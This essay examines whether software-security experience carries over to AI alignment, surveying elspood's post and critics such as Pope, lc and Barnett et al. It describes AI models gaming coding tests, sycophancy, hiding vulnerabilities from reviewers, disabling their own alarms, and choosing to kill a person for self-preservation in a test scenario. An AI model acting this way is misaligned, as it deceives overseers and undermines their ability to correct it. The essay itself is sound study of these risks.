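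elspood liked the tournament but was somewhat skeptical that it would produce deep insights. In elspood's experience, such exercises work best when each side prepares for a long time and the participants spend at least as long analyzing the result as playing. elspood also named a "significant danger": the breakers may run out of ideas, and people may mistake that for a win for the builders. The reader later suggested publishing how many days each proposal had gone unbroken, and such a number would invite exactly this mistake. It would measure how hard people had looked, while the system itself might be able to search much better than they could. The reader had a partial remedy, which was to give breakers far more time than builders, as a crude imitation of an AGI's advantage over its operators.

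In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), abramdemski prefers to treat the builder/breaker exercise as cooperative. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, and each takes the lead in avoiding one of two errors, accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one. This fits elspood's warning better than a contest does, because a breaker who runs out of ideas has not lost, and both players can remain unsure about the plan.

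### When the company survives the breach

The fifth lesson is titled "A Breach IS an Existential Risk". elspood worked for a few organizations that treated a security breach as a threat to their existence, but privately doubted this because of TJX, the American retailer that owns T.J. Maxx. In 2007 TJX disclosed that intruders had stolen data on at least 45.7 million payment cards. It took an after-tax charge of about $118 million in one quarter that year, and in 2009 it agreed to pay 41 states $9.75 million. elspood sums up the outcome as "TJX is up", meaning that the share price soon recovered and people forgot about the incident.

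When thieves steal card data, banks have to replace the cards and customers have to dispute the charges, so the company that failed to protect the data pays only part of the cost. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and it leads a company that cares only about profit to spend too little on security. Legal liability for software flaws is the usual proposal for correcting this, but elspood is even less optimistic about using it for AGI, because no one will be left to sue if an accident kills everyone.

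elspood thinks people should expect an unaligned AGI to kill everyone, and admits having only intuition for this, gained from 20 years of watching software fail. Probably no more than a few substantial programs could go a year under a million-dollar bug bounty without a payout. This is good reason to expect flaws in an AGI. It does not show that a flaw would kill everyone, since TJX had a serious flaw and did fine. That conclusion also needs the premise that an unaligned AGI would be powerful enough to do it, and the history of data breaches has little to say about that.

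### Can anyone build the fire alarm?

elspood writes that with AGI there will be no stock price to watch and "no fire alarm". On 9 February 2023 elspood returned to this claim in *Security Mindset Fire Alarms and Trigger Signatures*, which asks what alarm people could build with what they already know. Few readers followed. The forum guide *Security Mindset* lists the second post with 24 points and no comments, against 369 points and 42 comments for the first.

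The second post argues that an AGI alarm should use several different signals, because nobody knows what kind of trouble to expect. Some smoke detectors similarly combine two types of sensor, one that reacts quickly to fast-burning fires and one that is better at detecting smoldering ones. The alarm should be automatic, so that nobody can stop it through persuasion or bribery, and its warning should be unambiguous. Anyone should be able to test it easily, and some places require independent testers even for home alarms. People stop paying attention to drills that are always the same, so elspood would use a different scenario for each one.

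Unlike most smoke detectors, the one in an airplane bathroom has to work even when someone wants to start a fire, and US law imposes heavy fines for tampering with it. elspood thinks similar rules could protect AI alarms but should not be the only protection. A fine would not deter an AI system from disabling its own alarm, though it might deter the system's makers.

Then people need to know what to do when the alarm sounds. The ultimate response would be a button that stops all research on making AGI more capable, which elspood admits would be extremely difficult to build. A weaker signal could trigger a smaller response. elspood models this on the payment card industry's security standard, which requires more precautions from businesses that process more transactions. The industry imposed this standard on itself, and elspood thinks it arguably changed companies' behavior more than any traditional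 regulation did.

Yudkowsky originally argued mainly that a real fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. elspood assumes that people who helped design an AGI alarm will not need that social permission, since they will already have agreed on what the alarm means. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral wants a similar agreement from startups and says a business plan should state in advance which results ought to set off alarms. But a rival company that didn't join such an agreement can ignore it.

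*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that small warnings already exist, such as AI systems that scheme or pretend to be aligned, and that they have shaped public debate without being catastrophes. People still disagree about what these warnings mean, so they suggest danger without clearly establishing it.

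## Does experience from software security carry over to AI alignment?

LessWrong's readers liked elspood's post, and the forum's moderators curated it, which means they selected it for wider attention. The moderator who wrote the notice had learned from it both what the technical problems in security were and how people had responded to them. A later reviewer called computer security one of the best case studies for people working on alignment, and added that few writers had tried to connect the two fields. On the forum's guide page, a 2023 post that rejects the whole comparison has almost as many points as elspood's and more than five times as many comments. elspood's readers mostly argued over particular lessons, such as what the halting problem rules out. The dispute over whether security is a good guide to alignment at all happened mainly elsewhere.

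Rob Bensinger of MIRI relied heavily on the comparison. His essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives ten reasons for worry and is one of the few posts that link to elspood's. One reason is that people should start out pessimistic about getting reliably good behavior from any complex, safety-critical software, and more pessimistic still if the software is new, tangled and built in a race. In the history of computer security, he writes, robust software has almost always lagged far behind less robust versions of the same thing. He presumably cites elspood for this point. He thinks the point justifies massive concern even without premises about AI that is smarter than people.

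Bensinger's argument sets a starting estimate, so it depends on whether an AI model belongs in the same category as the software in that history. He quotes a conversation in which Aryeh Englander raised this doubt with Yudkowsky, who often compares alignment to launching a rocket. Englander said that some people think the rocket comparison is wrong, and that giving their view any weight should lower the estimate of risk. Yudkowsky answered that every very difficult problem attracts people who don't see the difficulty, so their optimism isn't evidence. He may be right to disregard how many people are optimistic, but their arguments still have to be considered.

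elspood was less sure of the comparison than Bensinger. In the exchange about formal proof, elspood called alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways". Yet the post treats the industry's failure to secure software as a sign of how hard alignment will be. If the two problems are orthogonal, failure at one says little about how hard the other is. The concession does not affect what elspood observed about developers and their incentives, but it weakens the step from insecure software to unaligned AI.

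### Why machine learning might be different

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, rejects the comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). The post responds to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky and does not address elspood. Pope argues that most fields are not like computer security, which is why most people find the security mindset so counterintuitive. He sees no reason to expect machine learning to be an exception.

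In cryptography, a small change can ruin a design. Pope points out that if programmers added random characters to a password after hashing it instead of before, the characters would be almost useless, since a thief could strip them off. Neural networks can withstand much larger changes. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can swap neighboring layers with little loss of performance. They can record how training on a task changed a model's internal settings, then add that change to the model along with others to give it several skills at once, or subtract it to make the model worse at the task. They can also join parts of separately trained models. Training usually still works if they double a model's size and change nothing else, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks would probably destroy the rocket.

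These results are good evidence that a small mistake in training doesn't necessarily ruin a model. But they are mostly about average performance, and the program in Yudkowsky's kilobyte example also performed perfectly on average. A model with two layers swapped might do just as well on ordinary tasks but behave differently on a rare input that nobody tested.

Whether security experience carries over to alignment depends a lot on whether having good values is like having a skill, which can get slightly worse without disappearing, or like a password check, which a single bad input can defeat. Pope thinks values are more like the skill. He argues that enough pain or starvation would make even a very moral person act badly, and nobody concludes from this that all humans are unaligned. He cares about whether a system steers toward or away from the situations that would break its values. People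 try to avoid being tortured, and he thinks it is far easier to create an AI with a similar preference than one that is immune to every attack.

### What a 99% success rate is worth

Pope also argues that training has no opponent. If a filter stops 99% of new attacks, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they reuse whatever worked, so the filter soon stops almost nothing. If a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, a company that uses it once has a 1% chance of failure, and the training process does not search for ways around the method. Pope calls such a method very close to a full solution.

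But companies train many models. Over 50 independent runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. That risk may be acceptable if people can spot the bad model and retrain it, but not if elspood is right that the first serious failure may kill everyone. Pope's 99% is also a share of training runs, not of tasks. A model that behaved well in 99% of its tasks would misbehave in 10,000 out of a million.

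Pope expects that developers could push 99% close to 100%, for example by training several models and having them check one another. If two runs each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail only once in 10,000 times. But as in Yudkowsky's example of the seven hidden keys, the probabilities can't be multiplied this way when the failures have a common cause. Pope argues that models trained in similar ways on similar data turn out much alike inside. He thinks this makes future AI less alien than Yudkowsky fears, but it also makes the checker more likely to share the flaw it is supposed to catch.

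### Where an adversary would come from

Pope grants that users attack AI models after release, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. His claim is about training an AI to have good values, before any such adversary exists.

A reader replied that training is a search through possible programs for one that scores well, so whoever chooses the score has to ask what other programs would score well. Pope answered that the mathematics of training isn't "thinking back" at anyone. The reader agreed, but said the AI that training produces may well be doing so. By the end they disagreed only about how many of the possible combinations of scoring rule and training data would produce an aligned AI. The reader thought very few would. Pope was more hopeful, partly because models already trained on large amounts of text are better at learning the rule their trainers intended instead of a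 shortcut that happens to fit the examples.

Arbital made a point similar to the reader's in 2017. The hard part is setting up a smarter-than-human AI so that it does not become adversarial, and this strains designers much as an intelligent opponent strains a cryptographer. If the security mindset is meant to prevent an adversary from arising, the lack of one so far is no objection, because designers would need that mindset most before an adversary exists.

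The pseudonymous quetzal_rainbow, in *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024), tried to explain how trouble can arise without an enemy. One example is a laboratory experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults. Some populations had fewer offspring, as a naive observer might have expected, but others matured more slowly, and others ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Selection favored every way of ending up with few adults, even though the insects were not working against Wade.

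quetzal_rainbow then imagines a company training a superhuman programmer. It rewards the AI for code that performs well and penalizes any vulnerabilities that reviewers find. One day the AI writes a program with a vulnerability that the reviewers can't detect. The program gets the highest reward, so training reinforces the habit of writing vulnerabilities that reviewers can't see. Nobody wanted this, including the AI at the start. The company had assumed that its reviewers would notice bad code, and training strengthened behavior that depended on this being false.

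Pope, discussing a different example, says we can avoid such outcomes by not rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he admits that this isn't easy. One reader asked whether he was just proposing to "use the true reward function". This is a fair objection, because the company in the example thought it was rewarding good code. But a reader of quetzal_rainbow's post pointed out that an intelligent system might know an assumption was false and do nothing about it. A false assumption seems most dangerous when behavior that exploits it earns more reward.

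Pope is right that nobody attacks a training run the way burglars attack a house, so a good part of the analogy doesn't apply. In particular, it makes little sense to block attacks one by one. But developers still have to ask what else would pass their test, a question that comes from security.

### When the warning is right and the remedy is wrong

In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), another pseudonymous writer, lc, approves of the security mindset but distrusts many of the security industry's warnings. "POC" stands for proof of concept, a working demonstration that a claimed flaw is real. "GTFO" is a rude way of telling anyone without one to leave. "Wordcelism" is slang for relying too much on verbal argument.

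lc thinks security rewards vague predictions of trouble. Nobody notices a large company that doesn't suffer a ransomware attack. People remember an expert who warned of something that later happened, and forget the warnings that came to nothing, so it pays to list everything that could go wrong. Alarming predictions also raise security researchers' salaries. And it is too easy to invent an attack that sounds plausible, because inexperienced attackers don't anticipate what competent defenders have already done. lc borrows a chess term for this, "seeing ghosts", which means imagining threats that aren't on the board.

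To show how a demonstration helps, lc imagines two conversations in the 1980s with the developer of fingerd, a small network program written in C. In one, a partygoer who has heard a little about security warns that C makes it easy to corrupt memory by accident. When the developer asks what an attack would look like, the partygoer guesses that an attacker might send a message too long for the space set aside for it and so overwrite the program's code. They agree to make the code impossible to overwrite. Years later, an attack does corrupt fingerd's memory, but in a different way, so the defense fails and most of the Internet goes down.

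In the other conversation, the developer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, discovers that the original idea was mistaken, and returns with a working attack on a sample program. An overlong message can make the program jump to instructions hidden in the message. The two agree to stop the computer from running anything stored in the part of memory that holds the message, which would have blocked this attack.

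But the Internet still goes down in this version of lc's story, because attackers find another technique. lc says the real solution would have been to change the language or its compiler so that programs couldn't corrupt memory at all. This is the kind of solution elspood calls scalable, and neither conversation arrives at it. The demonstration did produce a better patch and a correct understanding of the problem. lc also claims that large groups can build on a stock of confirmed failures, which is close to elspood's reason for making blacklists. They differ over unconfirmed failures. elspood wants people to keep listing ways an AGI might fail even though they have to imagine nearly all of them, and such a list could include many failures that aren't real.

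By lc's standard, elspood's claims about security are sound. A tester who reports the same XSS flaw every year can show the client a working attack each time. By contrast, elspood admits to having "only my intuition" for the claim that an unaligned AGI would kill everyone, yet is "unequivocal" about the risk.

A reviewer of lc's post pointed out that nobody should want a full demonstration in this case, and proposed the milder rule that people should either have a proof of concept or admit they are unsure. elspood admits to having no demonstration but remains sure of the outcome.

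Even when someone builds a demonstration of an alignment problem, people may disagree about what it shows, whereas in computer security the tester either gets in or doesn't. Pope gives the example of "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a search process to keep themselves going. A LessWrong user constructed a case in which one arose in gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments. The case was highly artificial and had only 16 dimensions, whereas real networks have millions or billions of adjustable settings. About two and a half years later, somebody else tried it with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons become less likely as the number of dimensions grows. People still disagreed about what it meant.

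### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Kraus recalls how gloomy Yudkowsky had already become by April 2022, less than three months before elspood's post. Yudkowsky announced then, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

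The central difficulty the book describes resembles elspood's fifth lesson. Up to some point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but then it becomes strong enough to do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They have a stake in the question, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. By their count, the chapter that explains why AI would be misaligned spends about 800 words on a conversation between two fictional aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, and cites almost no research on real models. They also think the theory can't be tested, because it treats friendly behavior as compatible with hidden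 hostility. They argue that a coworker's gift of cookies is also compatible with hidden hostility, but nobody suspects the cookies are poisoned without a specific reason.

Barnett and colleagues also see no sharp line between before and after. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time somewhere in that middle range, where people can observe problems and fix them, as they did to make cars and planes safe. AI models do strange things when someone attacks them with a carefully designed prompt, but Barnett and colleagues see no reason to think that future superintelligent AIs will work in an environment where inputs are chosen to make them fail.

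The complaint about parables applies only partly to elspood, whose examples come from real clients, though extending them to AGI is still an analogy. The point about hostile inputs seems weak, because OpenAI pays for reports of attackers hiding instructions in what its agents read, and a more capable agent with access to money would be a more attractive target. The argument about the middle range is much stronger because it leads to a prediction that AI systems will fail in ways that are serious enough to learn from but not fatal.

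### What real failures can show

The book's online appendix does list some misbehavior by real models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. In a hypothetical scenario Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what one would expect of AI models with alien drives that usually, but not always, lead them to be helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior is rare and all recognizably human. That may be true, but a reader of their essay pointed out that a superintelligent person could be dangerous too.

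Pope could fairly say of the cheating on coding tasks that nothing in the training process was plotting against anyone. But a model can learn to cheat without any adversary if training rewards code that only looks correct, which is what worried the reader who described training as a search.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's models became dramatically better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them and patched the problems it observed. Some of those problems are the kind of real failure that elspood expected alignment researchers to lack. But elspood's client also patched every attack it was shown without fixing the flaw behind them.

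Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradual progress would help. In an appendix, they compare AI to young dragons that people try to enslave. They argue that how quickly the dragons grow up hardly matters, because the adults will burn their owners either way. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can know this, because dragons don't exist. The GPT models exist, but none up to GPT-5 was strong enough to overpower humanity, so their record can't show whether the patches would work in a model that was.
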